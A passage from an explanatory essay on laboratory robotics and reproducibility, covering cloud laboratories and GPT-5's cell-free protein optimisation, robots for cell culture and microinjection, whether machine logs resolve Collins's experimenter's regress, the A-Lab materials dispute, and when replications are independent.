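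Removing a cap is an easy case because, like building a TEA laser, it has an obvious sign of success, so an agent can reasonably keep changing its code until the cap comes off. If the task were to measure a disputed effect, an agent that kept changing its code until it found the effect could be tuning the experiment to produce it, as Weber's critics suspected he had done with his thresholds.

### How a cloud laboratory works

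Scientists who use Ginkgo's cloud laboratory submit an experiment online, receive a cost estimate and, if they accept it, get the data when the work is finished. According to Scientific American, during a conference in February 2026, visitors typed requests in ordinary English and came to see the robots that afternoon, when dozens of experiments were running at once.

Each of Ginkgo's wheeled modules holds one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator. The module's arm moves plates on and off the instrument, and a track carries them from one module to the next. Software called Catalyst schedules the work so several users' experiments can share the same machines.

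At Emerald Cloud Lab, another cloud laboratory, the steps that users submit can be run on a liquid-handling robot or done manually, according to the documentation page *Experiment*. A user who sends identical instructions twice may therefore be relying on the skill of a technician they never meet.

Cloud laboratories could make it much easier to repeat other people's experiments, since anyone with the protocol file and enough money could order a second run. But that run would use the same machines and probably the same stock solutions as the first. Running the experiment at a competing company would be a better check, but for now that usually means rewriting the file. Erwin Gianchandani of the US National Science Foundation told Scientific American that he and his colleagues are trying to set hardware, software and data standards for a national network.

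### Cheaper protein from a remote laboratory

In the best-known cloud-laboratory experiment so far, OpenAI and Ginkgo tried to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells. Scientists mix DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, amino acids and a source of energy. Small changes to the mixture can greatly affect how much protein it makes.

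Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory. The model designed mixtures for plates with 384 wells, putting each of 78 mixtures in four wells. Robots filled the plates, incubated them and measured how brightly the test protein glowed green. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months the project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, 480 of them in the six main rounds.

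The codified part was narrower than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. GPT-5 described each plate in a fixed format, and software checked each description against rules on volumes, controls and available ingredients. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 changed a required volume and overfilled wells, and the team added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only two kinds of sugar, so they made no protein.

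People also did a lot of bench work:

- They grew the bacteria, broke them open and froze the lysate.
- They prepared the DNA, the stock solutions and a purified sample of the protein for calibrating the measurements.
- They loaded and unloaded the machines.
- They investigated why repeats of the same mixture gave such different results.

The last job needed the most judgement. In some early plates, results for identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's scientists tested by hand which solutions were forming solid particles and how accurately the machine dispensed each solution. After they diluted some solutions and made the solution of the amino acid tyrosine much more alkaline, the typical variation fell to 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves "practical details that need experienced operators".

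After the second round of redesign, the staff improved the lysate and the DNA, and also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the cheapest mixture other scientists had published. Results improved sharply in the next round, but because the staff made these changes together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the better lysate.

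### What the 40% figure means

The cost of a gram of protein is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the number of grams that the litre makes. For the published benchmark, this was

$1,676 / 2.4 = $698 per gram

The best new mixture made protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less, and used less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre of the mixture cost about $1,280. If it had yielded only 2.4 grams per litre, the protein would have cost about $535 per gram, a saving of 23%. Much of the saving therefore depends on how accurately Ginkgo measured the yield.

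The comparison used a published figure instead of testing the old mixture alongside the new one. Ginkgo made its own lysate and protein standard, so part of the difference may come from the laboratory rather than the recipe. After the robots had found promising mixtures, staff prepared 2 mL tubes by hand to match the earlier study, and the winning results came from those tubes.

The same mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes, 0.66 in a 96-well plate and 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plates. Even with an exact list of ingredients, another laboratory would not know to expect this tenfold difference. Incubation times also varied. Most plates were supposed to have 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others had six hours with shaking. Ginkgo recorded the actual times and gave them to GPT-5 from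 the fourth round onwards.

Neither the preprint nor OpenAI's account reports that another laboratory has repeated the work. Everyone who wrote the preprint is a current or former employee of the two companies. But outsiders can easily begin checking the result, because Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture. A stronger test would be for another laboratory to make its own lysate and run the old and new mixtures side by side. Testing other proteins would also be useful. When Ginkgo tried one of its best mixtures on 12 others, six appeared in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory stain.

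### Is a program a complete method?

The developers of these languages think formal protocols can make chemistry much more repeatable. Mehr and colleagues blame many problems on methods written in "incomplete and ambiguous prose" that experts have to interpret. They say chemists could instead exchange XDL files and run them on any robot with the right modules. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) also presents XDL as unambiguous and hardware-independent. Cronin founded two companies to commercialise digital chemistry, and several developers are listed as inventors on a patent for the system, so they have a financial interest in this view.

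Advocates of machine-readable protocols are right that written procedures can be ambiguous. One laboratory working from the unusually detailed TEA laser article still telephoned its authors. XDL's software reports a missing module before the experiment begins, and a procedure that runs contains enough information for at least one machine to carry it out.

That machine may have supplied some of the information itself. Stirring at 300 revolutions per minute mixes the contents of a narrow flask differently from those of a wide one, and a bigger stirring bar also changes the result. A file that gives only the speed works as long as everyone uses the same flask and bar. Adding both to the file would make it harder to run on other equipment. According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connecting instruments, procedures and data still takes substantial engineering even when software can execute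 the written protocol. That work requires some of the skill that chemists used at the bench.

Even in a formal language, programmers also cannot list a condition that nobody suspects. They can write down an incubation time because everyone knows that time matters, but the length of the TEA laser's leads would have been missing from the early files, as it was from the papers, because nobody yet knew it mattered. Code can still make such a condition easier to find. If two robots run the same file and get different yields, chemists can rule out the written steps and look at the equipment, the materials and the room.

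Cost limits how much of science will be written as code. After talking to people in the industry, Mahajan (2026) argues in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* that most laboratory protocols can be automated but often are not worth automating. Liquid-handling robots need a program for each task, which is worth writing when a laboratory repeats the task thousands of times. A new and surprising experiment may have been done only a few times, so the results that other scientists most want to check are among the least likely to come with code. Agents like the one in *WetRobo* could change this by making the code cheaper to write.

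## Robots that perform skilled manual techniques

A protocol file can specify a flow rate or an incubation time, but some bench techniques depend on how a person moves. Biologists learn how hard they can squirt liquid at delicate cells without harming them, and neuroscientists practise for years to slide a glass needle into a single cell. Robots can now do both. How engineers automated these skills matters to anyone checking the results, because only some methods produce settings that a person could use at the bench.

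### Two kinds of action

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided human actions into two kinds. People can copy a mimeomorphic action, such as keying a set number into a telephone, just by repeating its visible movements. A polimorphic action takes different movements in different situations, and only someone who understands the society can tell which are right. Collins's example in *The New Orthodoxy* is greeting, which stops working if a person does it in exactly the same way every time. The same movement can also be part of different actions, as when people sign their names to pay a bill, finish a love letter or surrender a country.

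The terms are easy to confuse. According to DevelopSense, a website about software testing, "mimeo-" refers to copying, as in "mimeograph", while "poli-" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city".

Balancing on a bicycle, the standard example of somatic tacit knowledge, is mimeomorphic, while riding in traffic is partly polimorphic. So the amount of practice people need is a poor guide to what machines can do. In the laboratory, the distinction predicts that machines can take over techniques that depend only on physical movement, even those that take people years to learn. They should struggle with decisions that depend on what other scientists would accept, such as whether a batch of cells is good enough for a particular use.

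*The Shape of Actions* does not imply that engineers can mechanise every mimeomorphic action. According to *Ways of going on* (1997), which applies the distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions to heart operations, some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated for that. A robot's success shows that the action was mimeomorphic, but its failure may show only that the action was too complicated. The prediction that robots can perform only mimeomorphic actions is therefore testable only if someone classifies the technique before the robot tries it.

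Growing cells, injecting them and loading samples into an instrument all look mimeomorphic. The movements vary, since one piece of tissue may bulge more than another, but the variation comes from the tissue and not from social convention. A machine with the right sensors should be able to adjust for it.

### Growing retinal cells

*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022) describes how a humanoid laboratory robot called Maholo turned human stem cells into retinal pigment epithelial cells, which doctors use in experimental eye transplants. The procedure takes more than a month. Partway through, the experimenter loosens the cells from their plate with the enzyme trypsin, dislodges them with jets of liquid from a pipette and moves them to new plates. A small slip can spoil the cells without anyone noticing for days or weeks.

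Cells that develop correctly make melanin and turn brown, so the team scored each well by the fraction of its area that was pigmented on day 34.

Kanda and colleagues first had the robot Maholo follow the usual manual procedure as closely as possible. Maholo moved at a different speed from a person and could not keep every well on a plate in trypsin for the same time, so they tried six trypsin times. Maholo made no errors, and brown cells appeared in all 48 wells. But even the best trypsin time gave an average score of only 0.44, which they considered too low. They suspected that the procedure left out physical details, including movements that people make without recording them.

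Instead of trying to find and copy those movements, they let software search for settings that suited the robot. It could change seven:

- the concentration of a chemical that blocks a growth signal, and how many days the cells spent in it
- the time in trypsin, the speed of the pipette's jets and how much of the well's floor the jets covered
- how quickly to reduce a serum substitute, and how many days to add three other chemicals.

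These settings allowed about 200 million combinations. The software fitted a statistical model to the scores so far, then chose 48 combinations for the next round, a method called batch Bayesian optimisation. After three rounds and 111 days of searching, Maholo had tested 143 usable conditions. The best single well scored 0.91.

The highest score in a large search is often partly luck, so the team repeated the five best conditions with three wells each. Their averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the original settings. The best condition was therefore 88% better:

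0.81 / 0.43 − 1 ≈ 0.88

That improvement is relative to the robot's own first attempt, not to an expert's work. The software changed the chemicals and the handling together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better handling.

A biologist working by hand could use the improved recipe's chemical concentrations and number of days, but nobody can hold a pipette's jet at a chosen speed in millimetres per second. Some of Maholo's methods would also be strange for a person. It could not set a pipette to every volume it needed, so it measured 260 microlitres by using a 200-microlitre pipette once and a 30-microlitre pipette twice.

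People made the decisions that look most polimorphic. They used earlier studies and expert opinion to pick the seven settings from a much longer list, and they decided that pigment was a reasonable sign of success. Kanda and colleagues warn that pigment is an incomplete measure, because clinical teams accept cells for transplant only if they pass several tests. After the search, the team purified the robot's cells and confirmed that they expressed the genes and proteins expected of retinal cells.

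Maholo has since been used beyond a single project. 2+2's *Лабораторія без людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a centre at the Institute of Science Tokyo where Maholo is one of about ten robots and people mostly supervise from a distance.

### Injecting single cells

To study how the brain develops, biologists inject dye or genetic material into individual stem cells in slices of embryonic brain. The experimenter has to push a fine glass needle just far enough into the tissue and withdraw it quickly. *Robotic platform for microinjection into single cells in brain tissue* (Shull, Haffner and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Autoinjector, a robot that does this under a microscope.

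A person first calibrates the robot, draws a line along the edge of the tissue on a screen and clicks on the tip of the needle. The robot then injects at regular intervals along the line.

The team represented the injector's manual skill with two settings, the pressure in the needle and its depth. Experimenters usually vary the pressure between 75 and 125 millibars. The robot succeeded in 35% of attempts at 75 and at 100 millibars, but in only 8% at 125. The team chose 75 to put less stress on the cells, then tried different depths. The robot succeeded in 68% of attempts at 10 micrometres, 22% at 15 and 11% at 25.

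With those settings, Shull and colleagues compared a beginner using the robot with two people working by hand.

| Who injected | Attempts | Success rate | Successful injections a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, by hand | 190 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Person with five years' experience, by hand | 181 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Beginner, with the Autoinjector | 864 | 44% | 15.5 |

A sample of one beginner and one experienced person is too small to generalize from, but the gap is large. This gap fits the prediction that a technique can be very hard for people and still be mimeomorphic.

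The technique depended on more than pressure and depth. At the same settings of 75 millibars and 10 micrometres, the Autoinjector succeeded 35% of the time in the pressure test, 68% in the depth test and 44% in the comparison with people. Something else must have differed between tests, perhaps the tissue slices or how the user marked their edges.

Robots have a smaller advantage over hand injection when the target is easier to hit. In *Design and developing a robot-assisted cell batch microinjection system for zebrafish embryo*, a robot pierced all 100 of its embryos, which are about a millimetre wide, while hand injection pierced 46 of 50. The robot took 20 seconds per embryo instead of 53, and 84% of the embryos it pierced hatched, compared with 72% of those pierced by hand.

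### Recording from neurons

Patch clamping measures the electrical activity of a single cell. The experimenter presses a glass pipette against the cell until the membrane seals tightly to the glass, then breaks through the membrane to record from inside. Poor aim or a leaky seal ruins the recording.

Engineers automated the steps of patch-clamp recording one at a time, mostly using feedback from images and electrical measurements. In early systems, a trained person had to replace the pipette after every attempt. The robot in *Cleaning patch-clamp pipettes for immediate reuse* cleaned its pipette and continued without help. After a person had chosen the target cells in a dish, it recorded successfully from six of ten in 33 minutes. In living mouse brains, where it worked without imaging the cells, it succeeded in 10 of 34 attempts.

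Robots also had trouble aiming the pipette, because their positioning error can be wider than a neuron. Gonzalez, Lewallen and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Pipette Positional Correction for Automatic Patch Clamp In Vitro*, trained a neural network to spot the error in microscope images and correct it before each attempt. *Automatic deep learning-driven label-free image-guided patch clamp system* describes software that also finds the neurons, which the operator of the pipette-cleaning robot had to do. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Fast Patch Clamp in Brain Slices*, used feedback to control how the seal forms, perhaps the step that depends most on an experimenter's touch.

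These robots' main advantage is that they can keep working without a trained person at the controls. They are not clearly more likely than people to succeed on any one attempt. *Patch-walking, a coordinated multi-pipette patch clamp for efficiently finding synaptic connections* describes a robot with two pipettes that recorded from 71 of 136 cells, or 52%. People working by hand with similar microscopes succeed 30% to 80% of the time.

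These robots still work much as a person would, with a pipette and a microscope, so an experienced neuroscientist could watch one and repeat what it does. Commercial machines for drug testing draw loose cells onto hundreds of tiny holes at once instead of steering a pipette to each cell. According to *Human iPSCs*, a review of heart cells grown from stem cells, such machines try to record from 384 cells in parallel and typically succeed with 20% to 30% of them, though some reports give 75% or more. At 25%, one run would still yield 96 recordings.

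Nobody could copy that procedure by hand, but a person can patch a few cells of the same type in the traditional way and see whether the measurements agree. This may be a better check than copying the machine, because a pipette and a plate with holes are likely to produce different errors.

### Robots that learn new techniques

The Autoinjector can do only one kind of job. Mahajan distinguishes "box" robots, such as machines that move liquid between plates, from robot arms. Arms could in principle use existing laboratory equipment, but someone has to work out the movements for each new task.

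One way to teach robots skilled techniques is to show them. *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026) proposes a small model that learns everyday laboratory tasks from demonstrations, because most existing systems rely on motions that engineers design in advance. A model trained this way can pick up movements that the demonstrator could not describe, much as the Glasgow physicists learned from watching Checkhov. But what it learns may not work in other settings. In *WetRobo*, a model trained on demonstrations in one laboratory failed in another. People can also learn very little by reading a trained model, since its skill is stored in a large set of numbers with no obvious meaning.

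Bai and colleagues had an AI agent work out the robot's movements by trial and error in Self-Building Labs, the University of Toronto system that made quantum dots. The agent uses photographs and equipment manuals to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and plans the movements in it. Large movements usually transfer well to the real robot, but gripping and inserting objects often do not, because an error of a millimetre is enough to make them fail.

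For those steps, the agent experiments on the real equipment, guided by cameras and force sensors. To put a plate into a tight holder, for example, the robot lowers the plate until it touches something, shifts it sideways, and pushes again once the force drops.

The robot's hardest task was loading a plate into a chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture. The manufacturer had designed the instrument for human hands, so the robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer without forcing it and set down the plate to within a millimetre. The final sequence had 32 actions. Most laboratory workers could do it after one demonstration. Injecting a brain cell takes people years to master, but the Autoinjector needed little more than a marked path and two good settings to do it.

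The agent took too long to reason through each movement during a real chemical procedure, so once a sequence of movements worked reliably, it saved the steps as a program, including what to do if a sensor reading was wrong. The program runs without the agent unless something unexpected happens. A person could read the program and learn what force counts as contact, but it would be more useful to someone with a similar robot than to someone working by hand.

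### The work that is left

People still did much of the preparation in these experiments. In the quantum-dot work, they mixed the stock solutions and pipetted them into the first plate by hand. When the agent learned to run RoboChem-Flex, an existing automated chemistry platform, the cameras could not show how deep a needle should go into a vial, so an operator had to help the agent find the right depth.

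Machines are also starting to do some of the setup. The A-Lab's staff had to make a fake finger to press a button, but when a stirring device in Toronto lacked a suitable vial holder, the agent designed one, printed it in plastic and had a robot arm install it.

Noticing that something has gone wrong may be harder to automate. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. Agents also acted on assumptions they should have checked, and sometimes disagreed with each other until a person stepped in. They work too quickly for anyone to watch every step. The team wants the system to refer unresolved problems to a researcher. This would help with problems the system recognises, but not with faults that no sensor detects.

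Supporters of automation think robots turn craft into settings that anyone can read. Kanda and colleagues call robotic work "an ideal parameterization of experimental procedures", because a robot keeps its movements constant and records any departure from the program. *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on their study, says the system reduces variability by removing people from some steps, but cannot yet do the whole job. The Autoinjector is strong evidence for this view, since a beginner using it with two good settings outperformed someone with five years' experience.

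The opposing view is that robots replace one craft with another. Engineers need experience to decide which settings to search, calibrate the equipment and work out why the same settings work one day and fail the next. Bai and colleagues write that adapting an automated laboratory often takes "tacit knowledge that is difficult to preserve or transfer", and they want to train researchers specifically to work alongside agents and robots.

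Both views are partly right, but about different stages of the work. Once a robot performs a technique reliably, using it takes much less skill than doing the job by hand. Getting it to that point, or adapting it to new tissue or a new room, still takes a good deal of skill, but a different skill from the one the robot replaced. A person who has learned to calibrate the Autoinjector knows which pressure and depth work best, but has not learned to hold a needle steady at ten micrometres. Without the robot, that person would probably do little better than the beginner who succeeded 7% of the time.

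## Whether complete machine logs remove the regress

A neuroscientist who injects a brain cell by hand leaves at most a notebook entry. A robot doing the same job can automatically record every command it receives and every sensor reading in a machine log. If people can look up exactly what an experimenter did, they may no longer need to judge from the result whether the experimenter did it well. That would break the circle Collins found in the dispute over Weber's bars.

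### The hopeful argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The regress arises because nobody can inspect an experimenter's competence, so people judge it by the result.
2. A complete log lets anyone inspect everything a robot did.
3. So people can judge whether the robot did the experiment competently without looking at the result.
4. The two sides in a dispute can then agree on which experiments were good, and accept whatever those experiments found.

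Weber's case partly supports the argument. A log of every run of his analysis program would have shown how many thresholds he tried, and reliable time stamps would have shown that the recordings he compared were made four hours apart.

But everyone would agree that those were faults. The argument also has to work when people disagree about what a good experiment looks like, and it depends on how complete a real log can be.

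### What a log holds

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the A-Lab. The software keeps database records of samples, devices, tasks and experiments. Each sample has its own identification number and a location history that stays in the database after the sample leaves the laboratory. While a task runs, the software stores its results and signals such as the changing temperature of a furnace. If a robot arm gets stuck or supplies run out, the software alerts a person and waits for them to confirm that they have dealt with the problem.

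A log like this can be very detailed and still miss things that affect the result.

| What a log can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|
| Commands, such as "dispense 10 microlitres" | How much liquid left the tip |
| Sensor readings, such as a furnace's temperature | The temperature of the powder in each crucible |
| The position of each sample | A spill on the way there |
| Camera images | Anything out of view or too small to see |
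| Raw measurements, such as an X-ray scan | Anything outside the range of the scan |
| A person's confirmation that they fixed a fault | What they did, and how well |

The gap between a commanded volume and a delivered one can grow quickly. Suppose a robot dilutes a drug tenfold, eight times in a row, by moving 10 microlitres into 90 microlitres of solvent each time. If a slightly blocked tip delivers only 9.5 microlitres, each step leaves the drug about 4.5% weaker than intended, and the final concentration is off by

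1 − (0.955)⁸ ≈ 31%

If a robot dispenses the wrong amount of liquid, every command in its log can still be correct. A sensor could catch the error by weighing the liquid, and the A-Lab does weigh its powders as it dispenses them. But a sample can change after the robot weighs it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab's repeated failures to make a compound of calcium, chromium, phosphorus and oxygen. The starting powders contained 0.66 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom, but a different instrument measured only 0.37 in a baked sample. If the metals stayed in the sample, about 44% of the phosphorus had escaped as gas. The team found this only because it suspected the loss and took an extra measurement.

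Part of the log also depends on what people report. Over a year and a half, the A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its samples to broken crucibles, and each time somebody had to remove the sample and tell the software. People also refill the powder bottles and clean the X-ray sample holders, and a careless cleaning could contaminate the next sample without leaving a trace in the log.

Experienced workers also notice things that no sensor reports. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) gives the example of how a pipette "feels" when something is wrong. A pressure sensor might detect the same problem, but somebody would have to know that pressure was worth recording.

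### Two matching logs and opposite results

Suppose two laboratories use the same model of robot to test whether a new compound slows the growth of nerve cells. One finds that the cells grow 10% more slowly, and the other finds no effect. Both repeat the experiment often enough to rule out chance. When they exchange logs, everything matches, including the commands, the temperatures and the time each plate spent in the incubator.

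Without the logs, each laboratory would probably have accused the other of sloppy work. The logs rule out most of those accusations. But the two experiments now look equally competent, and the logs give no reason to prefer either.

Something must differ between the laboratories. Perhaps nobody recorded the condition that matters, a sensor is wrong, or everyone counted a small difference as a match. Suppose the laboratories trace the difference to their plastic plates, which came from different batches. One batch might make the cells unhealthy, so that they react to a harmless compound, or the other might absorb the compound before it reaches the cells. To say which plates give the right answer, the laboratories seem to need to know already whether the compound slows growth, so the regress returns, now about plates instead of people.

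They could escape the regress by measuring how much of the compound stays in the liquid, a routine chemical test. But they would need to know some chemistry to think of that test, since nothing in the logs points to it.

A complete log is not enough to judge whether an experiment was competent. It can show that a robot followed its program, but people also need to know that the program specified the right things. In a new field, they may learn this only when the experiment works. For example, a perfect log of an early TEA laser that failed would have shown the builder following the published instructions.

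### Why a complete log is not enough

No log is absolutely complete, because somebody chooses what to record. The A-Lab handles its powders in open air. If one of them took up moisture on humid days, the log would show this only if somebody had fitted a humidity sensor. Laboratories can record more as they learn more. According to Scientific American, a new furnace system at the A-Lab will track reactions as they happen, whereas researchers now know only what went in and what came out. Video cannot show humidity, but it can capture other details that nobody thought to record. A film of the two breast-tissue laboratories, for example, would have shown the difference in stirring.

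Sensors need calibrating, because a complete log can still contain wrong readings. People can test a thermometer or a balance against standards that nobody disputes, so logging replaces some hard questions about a person's skill with easier ones about ordinary instruments. Calibration remains difficult for the instrument that measures the disputed effect itself. Physicists, for example, argued over whether electrostatic pulses were a fair substitute for gravitational waves when calibrating detectors.

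Matching logs show that two laboratories followed the same procedure, but the procedure could be wrong. The five centres that tested dasatinib over the same narrow range of doses would have had matching logs, which might have made that mistaken range seem more reliable.

In practice, two logs never match exactly, and a log does not show which differences matter. Suppose a laboratory compares its successful and failed runs on 1,000 recorded quantities, and flags any difference so large that it would arise by chance only 5% of the time. It should expect about 50 false alarms even if none of the quantities matters. Somebody has to decide which flagged differences to test by experiment, and this takes the kind of judgement the log was supposed to make unnecessary.

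### The A-Lab's new materials

The dispute over the A-Lab's results tests these ideas on a real laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, first published in Nature in November 2023, reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted.

Software judged each success from an X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks at different angles. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated and measured patterns match as closely as possible. A good match does not prove that the structure is right, since another structure may match equally well. The A-Lab's program was trained by trial and error to reduce the mismatch, using only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound.

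Soon after publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London criticised the analysis on social media. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to examine all 43 reported products, which included two that people had helped to make. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found errors in 35 of the 36 that the team had classed as full successes. Some had more than one:

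- In 24, there was no evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order.
- In 18, the calculated pattern was a very poor fit, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had set out to make.
- In 3, the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

The most common error concerns the order of the atoms, and it is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The prediction had magnesium and nickel atoms in fixed places. If the two metals are instead scattered at random over those places, the material is an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The ordered version should produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, and the published diffraction pattern did not have one.

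The spacing of the atoms fitted the mixture too. In mixtures like this one, the spacing changes steadily with the share of nickel, x. Pure magnesium oxide has a spacing of 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), pure nickel oxide 4.172, and the A-Lab's sample 4.203. So

x = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The recipe called for a quarter of the metal atoms to be nickel. The sample therefore contained the right ingredients in the right proportions, and the critics objected only to the conclusion about how the atoms were arranged.

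A better record of the same scan would have helped little with two other compounds. For one, which contains magnesium, vanadium and copper, a peak at 9.3 degrees would have distinguished the ordered version from the mixed one, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees. For the other, which contains tin, antimony and lead, the ordered and mixed versions have almost identical patterns, so a scan of this kind could hardly distinguish them.

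Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made only three of its 58 targets, and that other scientists had already reported all three.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, answered Palgrave's early criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he offered new evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. That evidence could not settle whether the compounds were ordered, because the ordered and mixed versions have the same ingredients. Chemistry World also quotes Ceder as writing that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

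In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the reanalysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

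| Account | Targets | Judged to have been made | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, original paper | 58 | 41 | 71% |
| Leeman and colleagues | 58 | 3 | 5% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, after the correction | 57 | 36, with 4 more inconclusive | 63% |

The gap between 5% and 63% comes partly from different definitions of success. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure, because the database they used can represent only ordered materials. Leeman and colleagues reject this criterion because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. A log cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as making the target, and Collins's regress depends on this kind of disagreement.

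The two sides also disagree about the evidence. The A-Lab's team reports that in all 36 cases the pattern can be explained only if the target is present, whereas Leeman and colleagues found known materials that they think explain the patterns better. The critics had to recover the measurements from published graphs with digitising software, without the instrument's settings, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. The A-Lab's team had the original data, but it also had an interest in defending its own paper.

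The critics were largely right that the materials were not new. Szymanski and colleagues now list earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for many of the targets, but found none for a few, such as KBaGdWO₆.

Neither side suggested that the robots had skipped a step or used the wrong powder, so a fuller log of the mixing and heating would have changed little. Releasing the raw measurements and instrument settings would have made the critics' work easier and their fits more reliable, but some cases needed a different measurement. Leeman and colleagues suggest X-ray diffraction on single crystals, which is more accurate than the A-Lab's powder method but requires somebody to grow the crystals.

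The critics found the errors because they were experienced chemists who could tell which known materials to compare with each pattern. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle mixed atoms, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what the robots have made. The log is of limited use without such people. Da Silva and colleagues worry that scientists who rely too much on automation will lose the ability to notice its mistakes.

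### What logs make easier

Defenders of logging can accept all this and still argue that logs change how disputes go. People's working habits usually leave no record, but a robot's actions are stored in a database that anyone with access can search. A record of sample positions like the one AlabOS keeps would have shown Vienna Sausage that its hot dogs used to spend half an hour on the way to the smokehouse. Ginkgo had recorded incubation times, so it could tell GPT-5 which plates had stayed in the incubator too long.

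Logs also preserve failures, which scientists often leave out of papers. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets, but the software used both failures and successes to build a list of 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients. Using the list, it could skip recipes that would lead to a product it had already seen, which sometimes cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%.

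Once people suspect a cause, robots can test it quickly. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. At that rate, the two nerve-cell laboratories could try each batch of plates hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. If they could make the effect appear and disappear at will, they would agree about what controls it even if they still disagreed about what it meant. This is a good reply to the complaint that logs do not show which differences matter, because experiments often can.

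A robot can vary only what its builders have made adjustable. The A-Lab's software could not choose to regrind a product and reheat it, although this is standard practice in solid-state chemistry. People retried 11 of the failed targets, either heating them to a higher temperature or regrinding and reheating them, and two of the 11 then succeeded.

Logs reduce the regress most when a dispute is about what somebody did, as much of the argument over Weber was. They also make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result as clumsy work. But Weber's claim that real waves came in longer pulses than the test signals was about the waves themselves, so even a perfect log of everything he did would not have settled it.

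The same limit applies to robots looking for a faint new effect. Their logs can rule out some explanations for a disagreement, but people still need another way to find out what a correct result would look like. The two nerve-cell laboratories would be arguing about plates, which they can test, rather than about whose robot handled the cells badly.

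## When two replications count as independent

The two nerve-cell laboratories could tell something was wrong because their results conflicted. If both had bought plates from a batch that made the cells unhealthy, both would have reported that a harmless compound slows growth, and the agreement would have looked like a successful replication. The value of agreement therefore depends on how likely the laboratories were to make the same mistake.

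### A definition from probability

Statisticians call two events independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. This definition needs a small change to suit laboratories, because two good laboratories testing a true claim should both confirm it. A positive result from one therefore makes a positive result from the other more likely, even though neither has done anything wrong.

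The trouble comes when the claim is false. Two replications are independent if, given that the claim is false, a false positive in one laboratory does not make a false positive in the other more likely. If F₁ and F₂ stand for the two false positives, then

P(F₂ given F₁) = P(F₂)

A practical test is to ask whether the news that the first laboratory had been wrong would make anyone trust the second one less.

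Whether two replications count as independent can depend on the claim being tested. If two laboratories' ovens both run hot, their results are not independent evidence of how fast a reaction goes at 40 °C, but they may be independent evidence of whether its product contains nickel. Shared faults can also hide real effects, as when five centres tested dasatinib at doses too low to show that it kills cells.

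### What robotic laboratories may share

Autonomous laboratories in different countries, run by people who have never met, could still have a lot in common. In this table, the protocol and software errors come from the drug study by Niepel and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| What the laboratories share | An error it could cause in all of them | A way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model | The pipette tips hold back some of a sticky liquid, so every dose is too low | Weigh the liquid that comes out |
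| Firmware, the software built into an instrument | An update makes every incubator run two degrees too warm | Use a separate thermometer |
| Protocol file | The highest dose is too low to show a drug's full effect | Have somebody else design the experiment |
| Reagent batch | An antibody also sticks to a second protein | Buy from another supplier |
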